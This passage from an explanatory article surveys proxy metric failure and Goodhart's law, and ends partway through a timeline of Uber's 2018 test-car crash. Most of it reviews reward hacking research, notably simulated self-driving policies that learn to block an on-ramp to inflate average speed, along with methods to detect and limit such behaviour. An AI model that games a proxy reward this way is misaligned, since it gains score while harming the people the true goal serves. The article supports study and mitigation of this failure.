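# Proxy metric failure in transport control, logistics and recommendation systems

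## What a proxy metric is and four ways it can fail

A proxy metric, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that people or machines optimise in place of a goal that is harder to measure. The goal is the outcome that the designer or the public wants. A transport authority, for example, wants short journeys and few crashes, but serious crashes are rare and hardly anyone records journeys from door to door, so it uses average speed, punctuality or the number of rule violations. A social media company wants people to find its service worthwhile, but it counts their clicks instead.

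Most proxies are useful most of the time, and large organisations could not run without them. Problems start when a proxy diverges from its goal, meaning that the proxy improves while the goal stands still or gets worse. Divergence requires a real link between the two at first, or nobody would have adopted the measure. It also requires optimisation pressure, which means that a system or a person searches hard for ways to raise the proxy. A city that only publishes its average traffic speed runs little risk of divergence, but the risk is much greater if it lets a computer set every traffic light to maximise that speed.

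### How an optimised system chooses

A system that controls traffic lights or ranks posts repeatedly measures the current state, such as the queue at each junction, and predicts the result of each available action. It then scores each prediction and takes the action with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as a space of options, a function that assigns each option a score, and the choice of an option that scores highly. The proxy metric is used in the scoring step. Bad measurements and predictions also cause harm, but they do so by changing the scores, because the system chooses by score alone.

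In many controllers, engineers write both the score and the rule for acting on it. In others, a program learns the rule by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward function is the formula that computes the reward, and the policy is the learned rule that determines an action for each situation. A reward function for a delivery robot might give one point per parcel and subtract five per collision. Nothing in training would then reflect the designers' other aims, such as not blocking the pavement. Researchers call it reward hacking when a trained policy scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one.

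A proxy can work without matching the goal's exact values. According to the review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a reward is misspecified when it does not rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. For example, a speedometer that reads 10 per cent high on every road can still be used to identify the faster of two routes, but one that reads high only on motorways may make the slower route look faster.

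A recommender is a system that chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person, usually by predicting what that person will click or watch and ranking the candidates by that prediction. Its operator commonly evaluates a new version with a randomised experiment, which randomly assigns some users to the new version and the rest to the old one. The groups then differ only by chance and by the change itself, so a large difference in outcomes is good evidence of what the change did, but only for the outcomes the operator recorded.

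The optimiser can also be a person. A depot manager whose bonus depends on a monthly figure guesses how each option would affect that figure and chooses on that basis.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart gave a paper on the United Kingdom's experience of monetary management at a conference in Sydney. He remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." This became known as Goodhart's law. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his paper as containing the first reference to it.

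According to a first-person account attributed to Goodhart, which an unsigned blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), central banks began setting targets for the money supply in the early 1970s to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one of several definitions of what counts as money) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. The account says that by 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. It describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The repost is a weak source, but Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* also reports that Goodhart called it a throwaway remark.

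Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized this wording in 1997, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin in 1996.

Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities, money and income, that tends to fail when a policymaker relies on it. The popular wording leaves out the second quantity, which makes it a claim about any measure, and it also drops the "tend to". Read literally, it is false, since many targets still measure what they measured before. Neither wording covers how much pressure it takes for the relation to fail, whether the goal then stops improving or gets worse, or why the relation fails.

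According to the reposted account, authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. The popular wording omits this point.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model a regulator, their word for whoever is optimising, who cares about a goal but can act only on a metric. The regulator permits only those states of the system in which the metric is above some threshold, and applies more pressure by raising that threshold. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by which the relation between metric and goal can then collapse.

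Regressional failure comes from noise alone. Anyone who selects on an imperfect proxy selects for both the goal and the gap between the proxy and the goal. Suppose a city tries 200 traffic signal plans, one day each, and keeps the one with the shortest measured journeys. That plan is probably good, but it probably also ran on a quiet day and will save less time next month than it did in the trial. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact metric.

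Extremal failure happens when optimising a proxy takes it outside the range in which anyone had checked its link to the goal. Suppose a bus company's records cover streets with 4 to 12 buses an hour, and within that range more buses go with shorter journeys. A scheduling program that maximises buses per hour then sends 90 an hour down one street, where they queue at the stops and journeys take longer. The company's model may have been too simple, with an error too small to notice in the data, like a straight line fitted to the start of a curve. Or the model may have been right within the old range, but a different relationship holds outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which changes the relationship between measured wind and damage.

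Causal failure occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Suppose a town that wants more cycling notices that bicycle racks are full when cycle lanes are busy, so it measures cycling by rack occupancy. The transport department then removes half the racks, and occupancy rises although nobody cycles more than before. In this crudest form of causal failure, the regulator sets the metric directly, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to a teacher altering grades. A regulator can also intervene on an intermediate step between the goal and the metric, so that the metric no longer tracks the goal, or on a shared cause of both. For instance, if a teacher drills general exam technique, scores on two different tests may both rise, but each becomes a worse predictor of the other.

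Causal failure can happen even when a planner understands how the system works. For example, a planner with an accurate model of the wind in a valley may build so many windmills that they slow the wind that drives them.

Adversarial failure involves a second party with aims of its own. Suppose the same town starts to pay a bus firm for every boarding, hoping to get people out of their cars. The firm splits a through route in two so that each passenger has to board twice, and its income rises while journeys get slower. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In their model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal. The agent therefore looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked or assumed was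 fixed. For the bus firm, that cause is the number of changes per trip.

An agent can do harm without any such payment if it knows in advance what the regulator will select on. It then ties its own interest to the part of the metric that is unrelated to the goal. For example, a tram builder who learns that the city ranks bids by acceleration on an empty track can offer a motor that does well in that test but needs the builder's own expensive spare parts. The more weight the city gives to acceleration, the more likely it is to choose this motor and have to buy those parts.

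### What noise does to the best scorers

Noise looks like the mildest of these troubles, and under one common assumption it is. Write the proxy as the goal plus an error:

M = G + noise

Let the goal and the noise be independent of each other, and let both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected goal value of an option whose proxy score is m:

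E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[G] − E[noise]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

E stands for an average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread. If the goal and the noise both average zero and have equal variances, the fraction at the end is one half. An option that scores 3 on the proxy then has an expected goal value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected to be noise. The expected goal value rises to 2.4 if the noise has a quarter of the goal's variance and falls to 0.75 if it has three times the goal's variance.

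In the equal-variance case, an option that scores 2 has an expected value of 1. An option that scores 3 is still a better bet, and one that scores 4 is better again. Expected value rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that if normal noise is the only thing wrong, the goal must keep rising with the proxy. The top scorer is therefore still the best choice, even though it can be expected to fall short of its score.

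This reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values (those in the far end, or tail) are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For example, a planning office might score a million candidate timetables whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scores are exact for all but 100 timetables, to which a software fault adds between 10 and 1,000 points regardless of merit. If the office keeps the top 10,000, their average true value is about 0.99, because only one in a hundred has a faulty score. If it selects harder and keeps only the top 100, all of them have faulty scores and their average true value is about 0.5, no better than picking at random.

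When the noise in a proxy has a heavy tail and the goal does not, an extreme score most likely comes from one enormous error on an ordinary option. With bell-curve noise, huge errors are so improbable that a very high score most likely comes from a good option with a fair amount of luck.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a version of this. Their goal again lies evenly between 0 and 1, and their noise follows a power law, with a density that falls off as x^(−β) for some β above 3. Power-law noise has a peculiar property: given that it exceeds x, its expected value is x + x/(β − 2), so the higher the level it has passed, the further beyond that level it tends to lie. Now set a high bar m for the proxy. An option with goal value g clears the bar only if its noise is at least m − g, and the expected score of the options that clear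 it is

m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

which gets smaller as g gets larger. A worse option needs a bigger error to clear the bar, and bigger errors overshoot by more. Among the top scorers, then, proxy and goal are negatively correlated. As the bar goes up, the average goal value at first climbs, then drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection at all.

By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for such noise, even a proxy that correlates with the goal at 0.9 may do harm when one keeps fewer than about half of the options. At 0.99 the limit is about 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal noise and a correlation of 0.99, the limit under their corresponding formula is roughly one option in 50 billion.

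These are warnings about bad cases, not general limits. If the goal also has a power-law tail, but a thinner one than the noise, the harm can begin much later, when selection reaches about one option in four million in one of their examples. If the goal's tail is heavier than the noise's, the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a small recommender whose user drifts towards whatever the recommender has already shown. They compared 100,000 settings of the recommender using a test that underestimated this drift. Across the settings, test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8, which most engineers would accept. The setting with the highest test score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score among the settings was 56,539. The simulation has one user and represents content as a single number, and El-Mhamdi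 and Hoang do not offer it as compelling evidence about real platforms. It does show that a feedback loop between a system and its users can cause very large errors.

All the proofs so far assume that the error is independent of the goal, but real errors often depend on it. A crash-risk score, for example, might be least accurate for the drivers the insurer knows least about. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and classify what can happen as selection tightens without limit.

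| Outcome | What happens as selection tightens | A case that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| None | The proxy stays informative and the goal goes to its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent noise |
| Benign | The correlation among top scorers fades to zero, but the goal still goes to its maximum | Normal goal and normal noise |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, independent power-law noise |
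| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed noise that tends to be larger for worse options |

The example with the score of 3 is benign in this sense because the expected goal value keeps growing, although the proxy can hardly rank the members of a very select group. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that normally distributed errors stay benign even when they correlate with the goal, provided that the goal varies more than the error. The two papers define "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) use it for a negative correlation among the top scorers, while Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use it for cases where the goal value falls as low as it can go. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case, where the goal value ends at the average, is therefore only weak under the 2025 definition.

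The strong outcome rests on one constructed example, which is strange because noise with a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what happens with independent noise. For someone with a real metric, it probably helps to know which options the largest errors favour, as well as how large the errors get. Errors that fall on good and bad options alike can erase everything gained by selecting, while the optimiser can end up worse off than with no metric if the errors favour bad options.

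### Pressure comes in amounts and kinds

A proxy that is safe when a weak agent maximises it can become dangerous when a more capable agent does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises this. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, a modest amount of information allows a proxy that improves on present performance. The result is abstract, and the paper gives no method for finding the safe level of capability in a given case.

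Whether a proxy fails also depends on how it is optimised. Engineers who train a policy by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this precaution can fail when the reward has heavy-tailed error, because some policies then earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with little penalty and no real gain. A simpler method, best-of-n selection, draws n candidates from the original policy and keeps the one that scores best. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this method avoids the severe form of the failure. Its analysis allows for tails much heavier than a bell curve's but excludes power laws, so the finding does not conflict with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst results, which depend on power laws.

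### Where the four types blur

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the types often occur together. The case of the bus firm that split its route is adversarial because of who acted, and causal because the firm raised boardings in a way that had nothing to do with getting people out of cars. The heavy-tailed timetable scores are also hard to classify. That failure is regressional because it came only from selection on noise, yet it appeared only among extreme scores, as an extremal failure would.

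Measurements do not always show which type of failure has occurred. Gao and colleagues ran an experiment with language models of the GPT-3 generation, in which a large model that scored answers stood in for the true goal and smaller models trained on its scores served as proxies. They then optimised answers against the proxies, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection with n as high as 60,000. The true score rose at first and later fell. Since normally distributed noise alone cannot produce a fall, they attributed it mainly to extremal failure, because the optimised answers had become unlike those the proxies were trained on. They interpreted the part of the proxy's gain that never appeared in the true score, even early on, as regressional failure.

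These curves would not have revealed causal failure. Suppose that informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy model learns to reward length. Selecting on its score then brings in longer answers that are no more informative. On a graph, the proxy gains more than the goal, just as it would if the proxy were noisy. To tell the two apart, one would have to lengthen some answers deliberately and see whether their quality changed. Gao and colleagues treat causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant use the term only for interventions and would classify selection on a misunderstood feature, as in this example, as regressional or extremal failure.

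The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes the typology on different grounds, arguing that regressional failure is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Height predicts basketball skill imperfectly, so a scout who picks by height will miss the best player. But height was an imperfect measure before the scout used it and is no worse afterwards, so the example fits neither Goodhart's wording of the law nor the popular one. This argument seems right for normally distributed noise. However, it assumes that average skill keeps rising with height even among the tallest players. Heavy-tailed noise can make that assumption false without any adversary or intervention, so there is good reason to keep the category.

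The post also objects that "adversarial" covers too much, from executives who inflate their reported earnings to incentives with a badly placed threshold. Manheim replied that this type was indeed less clear than the others. He added that failures among several agents are fundamentally single-agent failures caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes whose actions caused the failure, and one of the other three types is still needed to explain how the proxy stopped tracking the goal.

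### Four questions for any case

Asking four questions about a case is therefore more useful than looking for its one correct label. The first is what the goal was. The answer has to be a result in the world, and it helps a great deal if someone measured that result separately from the proxy, because otherwise one can only suspect a divergence. The second is what the proxy was. The answer needs the exact formula, including its thresholds and whatever it omits. For example, counting boardings rather than passengers earned the bus firm a second fare.

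Cases of proxy failure differ in who applied the pressure to improve the proxy and where its link to the goal broke. The pressure may come from a learned policy that tries millions of actions in a simulator, an engineering team that compares versions of a product, or a driver or firm responding to a score. A policy in training can find only what its simulator permits, while a firm can also renegotiate the contract. The link may have broken because the proxy was noisy, the search went beyond the familiar range, or someone changed the number by means that bypassed the goal. Several of these can be true of the same case, and they can be impossible to tell apart from the proxy's record alone.

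## Average speed as the target in simulated traffic

Researchers can compute both the proxy and the goal for every run in a road simulator, so they can directly measure any divergence between the two. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this for self-driving cars at a highway on-ramp in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained the cars to maximise average speed as a proxy for short journeys. The more capable versions raised the average by stopping on the ramp and never joining the highway.

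### Why the car stops

Most cars in the simulation follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely accepted approximation of human driving. These cars go as fast as possible but tend to slow down when too close to the car ahead. A learned policy sets the acceleration of a few other cars, based only on the position and speed of each car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

In the version of the task used in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), the true reward combines commute time (weight 1), acceleration (1) and the distance to the car ahead (0.1). The proxy has the same terms and weights, except that speed replaces commute time.

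If the learned car merges, the highway car behind it is now too close and brakes, the next one brakes too, and a string of cars loses speed. If the learned car stops on the ramp instead, its own speed drops to zero, but no highway car has to brake. The average gives every car the same weight, and the highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, so their gain outweighs the loss. A training run in which the car waits on the ramp therefore gets more reward than one in which it merges, and the training algorithm makes waiting more likely. After enough rounds, the car no longer merges.

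A stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount after an hour as after a second, because its speed cannot go below zero, whereas its commute time keeps growing while it waits.

### An example with invented numbers

A 1 km stretch of highway receives 20 cars a minute, and a ramp adds 2 more. When the ramp cars merge, all traffic moves at 40 km/h and takes a minute and a half to cover the stretch, which therefore holds 33 cars. If a car controlled by a learned policy stops at the end of the ramp, the ramp cars queue behind it. The highway cars speed up to 60 km/h and take only one minute, so the stretch holds 20 cars. The sensors cover the stretch and the last four places on the ramp. Once those places are full, the measured average is 50 km/h, up from 40, because 20 cars are moving at 60 km/h and 4 are stationary.

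The measure of the goal is the total time that all drivers spend on the road or in the queue. Each minute, this total grows by one minute for every car present.

| Minutes since the car stopped | Cars in the queue | Average speed at the sensors | Average speed including the whole queue | Total driver-minutes, ramp blocked | Total driver-minutes, cars merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 km/h | 40 km/h | 125 | 165 |
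| 13 | 26 | 50 km/h | 26 km/h | 429 | 429 |
| 60 | 120 | 50 km/h | 9 km/h | 4,800 | 1,980 |

Because the sensors don't cover the whole queue, the average speed they measure stays a quarter higher than before while the queue grows without limit. If they did cover it all, the average would be back at 40 km/h after five minutes and would keep falling.

The length of the test also matters. Blocking the ramp saves time overall for the first 13 minutes, so it would look better on both measures in a ten-minute trial. The policy's solution is not absurd in itself, because traffic engineers use signals to hold cars on ramps and keep highways flowing. But the proxy doesn't limit how long a car may wait.

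### Nine proxies and more capable models

Pan and colleagues built four simulated tasks in which a policy had to drive, set COVID restrictions for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks and distinguish three kinds of flaw.

A misweighted proxy includes the right aims but weights them wrongly, for example by penalizing acceleration too little relative to commute time. In an ontological error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as speed instead of commute time to measure congestion. In an error of scope, the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. In the example above, sensors that miss most of the queue add an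 error of scope to the ontological one.

As the policies became larger, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Three of these were traffic proxies: rewarding speed instead of commute time, monitoring speed only near the merge, and penalizing lane changes too little. Penalizing acceleration too little did not have this effect. In Riverraid, where the true reward was the game score, one proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies still did better on both the proxy and the true reward, because a plane that survives longer passes more checkpoints, which earn points. It would have been hard to predict from the formulas alone which flaws would lower the true reward.

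The main experiment varied the size of the policy's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. Larger networks generally achieved a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of the five bad cases, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. At the on-ramp, small networks learned to merge and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped the controlled car. Testing only small networks would have given a designer little warning of this, so Pan and colleagues also proposed a detector for abnormal policies.

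Stopping a car is not a complicated manoeuvre, so the larger networks were probably better at finding this solution in training, not at carrying it out. Pan and colleagues treat size only as a stand-in for capability and checked three others:

- In the traffic task, they rounded the policy's chosen accelerations more or less coarsely. With finer control the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.
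- In the COVID task, they gave the policy better information by testing more of the population. The proxy reward again stayed similar, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.
- In Riverraid, they trained for longer with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true one fell. The same kind of flaw had done no harm when they varied only the size of the network.

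In the first two results, unlike in the usual picture of divergence, the true reward fell without any clear gain in the proxy. Someone who watched only the proxy would have missed the drop.

### A definition based on correlation

In these experiments, a policy counts as bad when its true reward drops, but this criterion doesn't define what makes a proxy reasonable. A car trained to maximise commute time would perform terribly, yet nobody would say it had exploited a good measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy with some typical behaviour in mind, which they call the base policy. In the traffic task, the base policy is a model of ordinary human driving.

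Their definition has two parts. First, the proxy reward must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Second, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy ends up with a lower true reward than the base policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

R is the true reward, π is the optimised policy, and J is the average reward a policy earns, with later steps counting for less. The on-ramp policy meets both conditions because higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when the cars drive as people do, and the policy that maximises speed produces far longer commutes than human driving does.

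An earlier definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, was so strict that practically only a rescaled copy of the true reward counted as safe. Laidlaw and colleagues allow the proxy to be wildly wrong in situations that the base policy never reaches, which better describes how people choose measures. However, whether a policy counts as reward hacking then depends on the base policy. If the base policy drives badly, an optimised policy can miss most of the possible improvement and still not count as reward hacking.

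Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between proxy and true reward in the on-ramp case, the only negative one among the task and proxy pairs they tested. This is compatible with the claim that speed and commute time go together, because they calculated the correlation across whole runs of policies that they were training on the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues calculated it across single moments of human-like driving. The correlation depends on the behaviour that produced the data as well as on the measure, so if an agency finds a strong correlation in last year's traffic records, it may not hold under a new controller.

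In Pan and colleagues' other tasks, the correlation was usually positive and stayed fairly high even for policies that had become worse by the true measure.

### Penalising new situations instead of new actions

Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the on-ramp policy reached situations where nobody had checked the link between speed and commute time. This makes it an extremal failure. To remedy this, Laidlaw and colleagues reward the proxy but subtract a penalty for leaving the situations that the base policy produces.

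To do this they use a policy's occupancy measure, which gives the share of time the policy spends in each situation, or in each combination of situation and action. As in J, later steps count for less. Multiplying the reward for each combination by its share and adding the results gives the policy's average reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same reward under any reward function, including one that nobody has written down, so staying close to the base policy can protect an unknown goal.

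The more common penalty, which developers use to train language models, compares only the actions that two policies would take in the same situation, but small differences in action can add up. Suppose a human driver at the end of the ramp has a 10 per cent chance of pulling out in any given second, and a learned car has a 1 per cent chance. In each second both will most likely wait, so their actions differ little, but the human waits on the ramp for 10 seconds on average and the learned car for 100.

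Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in the diabetes task. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They also prove that for almost any penalty on actions, there is an environment where a policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward.

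For a penalty on the occupancy measure they can give a guarantee:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the two occupancy measures differ. It becomes very large if the new policy spends much of its time in situations that are rare under the base policy.

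With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the penalty is 0.6, so the true reward must improve by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the same proxy gain requires a divergence of 4, the penalty is 1.2, the lower bound is negative, and the true reward may have fallen.

The guarantee assumes nothing about the true reward except its correlation with the proxy under the base policy, but someone has to know or guess that correlation to set the penalty. The guarantee also requires that the new policy never enters a situation the base policy never enters. Even then, it may be of no use in a given case. For any correlation, Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples where a better policy exists but the right-hand side can never rise above zero.

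### The traffic results

Laidlaw and colleagues trained each kind of policy five times and tried several penalty strengths. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, at the best strength. The true reward subtracts commute time, so the values are negative, and those closer to zero are better. All the penalties in the table use the chi-squared divergence.

| Policy | True reward in traffic (thousands) |
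|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy without a penalty | −57.38 |
| Base policy (human-like driving) | −2.28 |
| Proxy with a penalty on situations only | −2.18 |
| Proxy with a penalty on actions only | −1.29 |
| Proxy with a penalty on situations and actions together | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without a penalty, the policy did about 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the best penalty, a policy trained on the same flawed proxy did clearly better than human-like driving and achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement possible from training on the true reward.

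In traffic, though, the advantage over the ordinary penalty on actions was small, since that penalty achieved 73 per cent. A penalty on situations alone achieved only 7 per cent, possibly because its guarantee requires a reward that ignores actions, whereas the traffic reward, as Pan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues describe it, includes acceleration. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a milder measure of divergence on situations alone. The median was −1.34, but the standard deviation across the five runs was 22.6, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

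The other tasks give better evidence for occupancy measures. In the diabetes task, the goal is the patient's health and the proxy favours cheap treatment, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. The base policy scored −72.6, the best penalty on actions gave −73.4 and the best penalty on occupancy gave −47.6. In the pandemic task, too, only penalties on occupancy meaningfully improved on the base policy.

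All these figures are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody could do this in practice, because the true reward would be unknown.

### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition but assume that the true reward could be any function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For each candidate policy, they find the function in this set that gives it the lowest score. They then train the policy to make this lowest score as high as possible.

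The calculation gives a formula much like the one above, with a reward for the proxy and a penalty for changing the occupancy measure. As before, the method offers no protection in situations that the base policy never visits. The correlation does not constrain the reward there, so it could be arbitrarily low.

This was a practical problem for the earlier method. Neither group can compute occupancy measures exactly, so both train a second neural network to distinguish the base policy's behaviour from the new policy's, and use its output as an estimate. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so the method's policies still visited some situations that the base policy never reached. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits without any change to the theory.

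A second version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This rules out some far-fetched worst cases and shows which features a policy is vulnerable to. But it fits the on-ramp case poorly, because the proxy includes speed and leaves out commute time. When Liu and colleagues tested policies against rewards built from the true features, this version's performance dropped, while the general version's dropped only slightly.

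Both versions were competitive with the earlier method on the true reward and had better worst-case scores, which is not surprising because they optimise the worst case. However, Liu and colleagues excluded from the worst-case scores any runs in which a policy entered situations the base policy had not encountered, and reported separately how much time it spent in them.

They still had to choose r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. For traffic, this was r = 0.3. This avoids using the true reward, but they acknowledge that it leaves unclear which worst case is the meaningful one.

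### Asking people to correct the reward

Another approach is to collect new information about the goal. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction to add to it. They first train a policy on the proxy. A judge then compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and decides which are better. They learn the correction from these judgments, train a new policy on the corrected reward, and repeat the process.

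At the on-ramp, a judge would presumably prefer a run where cars merge to one where they stand still. Either raising the reward for merging or lowering the reward for standing still could account for this preference. The method is biased toward lowering rewards, because many flawed proxies reward some unintended behaviour too highly. It is also designed to leave the proxy unchanged where it agrees with the judge.

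The method usually needed fewer comparisons than the alternatives across the four tasks, with traffic the exception. After the first two corrections, it only matched a standard method that learns a reward from comparisons alone, and it never beat all its competitors in traffic by a statistically significant margin. But its traffic results were more stable than theirs, which matters if nobody can check the true reward before using a policy. These figures are averages of only three training runs.

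This method does not need a value for r, but it assumes that the judge's preferences reflect the true reward, apart from random errors that become rarer as the difference between two runs grows. In the experiments, a program judged the runs using the true reward. A person would have to watch two complete traffic runs and weigh a slightly faster highway against a few cars that never get on. People might do this well when a ramp is completely blocked, but less well when it is only slow.

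### What carries over to real roads

None of the four papers tested a policy on a real road, and the three later ones reused the traffic task from Pan and colleagues. The later results therefore do not independently confirm that average speed fails as a target at an on-ramp.

The simulation shows that the failure can occur without an adversary, a broken sensor or an obviously foolish measure, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. Pan and colleagues set out to write flawed proxies, so five failures in nine is not an estimate for proxies in general. The factor of 25 would not generalize either, because a stopped car's commute time keeps growing until the run ends, so the result depends on the run's length.

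Real drivers would also respond in ways that the Intelligent Driver Model leaves out. Someone stuck behind a stationary car might drive around it, take another route or complain to the operator. A commercial self-driving car would also have rules about where it may stop, so a complete blockage would probably not last long. A more realistic worry is a controller that makes ramp traffic wait two minutes longer than necessary, since few people would notice.

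Average speed has the same flaw on real roads as in simulation, because a stopped car counts as zero however long it has been there. Real measurements can make this worse. Many roadside detectors record the speed of cars as they pass, so the average omits any car that never reaches the detector.

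## Ride smoothness and emergency braking in Uber's 2018 test-car crash

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The engineers designed this delay deliberately, whereas the simulated car that stopped on the ramp learned its behaviour by optimising a reward.

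### Why a cautious car gives a jerky ride

A self-driving car estimates what is around it from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These estimates contain errors, so a cloud of steam can look solid or a parked car can seem to be pulling out. Software that brakes hard at the slightest chance of a collision will often stop for nothing, which is known as phantom braking, while software that waits until it is certain will brake too late for some real hazards. Changing how certain the software must be before it brakes makes one error less common and the other more common. Reducing both requires better detection or prediction.

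Developers measure how harsh a manoeuvre is by its acceleration and its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) says that abrupt or sustained acceleration can cause discomfort and motion sickness. Frequent harsh braking also suggests that the software often misjudges its surroundings. A low count of harsh manoeuvres is therefore a reasonable proxy for whether a car carries people comfortably and avoids hitting anyone. Benchmark scores for self-driving planners include comfort terms, and some insurers penalise human drivers for hard braking.

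The count can fall because the software makes fewer mistakes, or because it stops acting on its alarms.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

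| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the last two predictions |
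| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering plan no longer works; one-second pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Operator takes the wheel |

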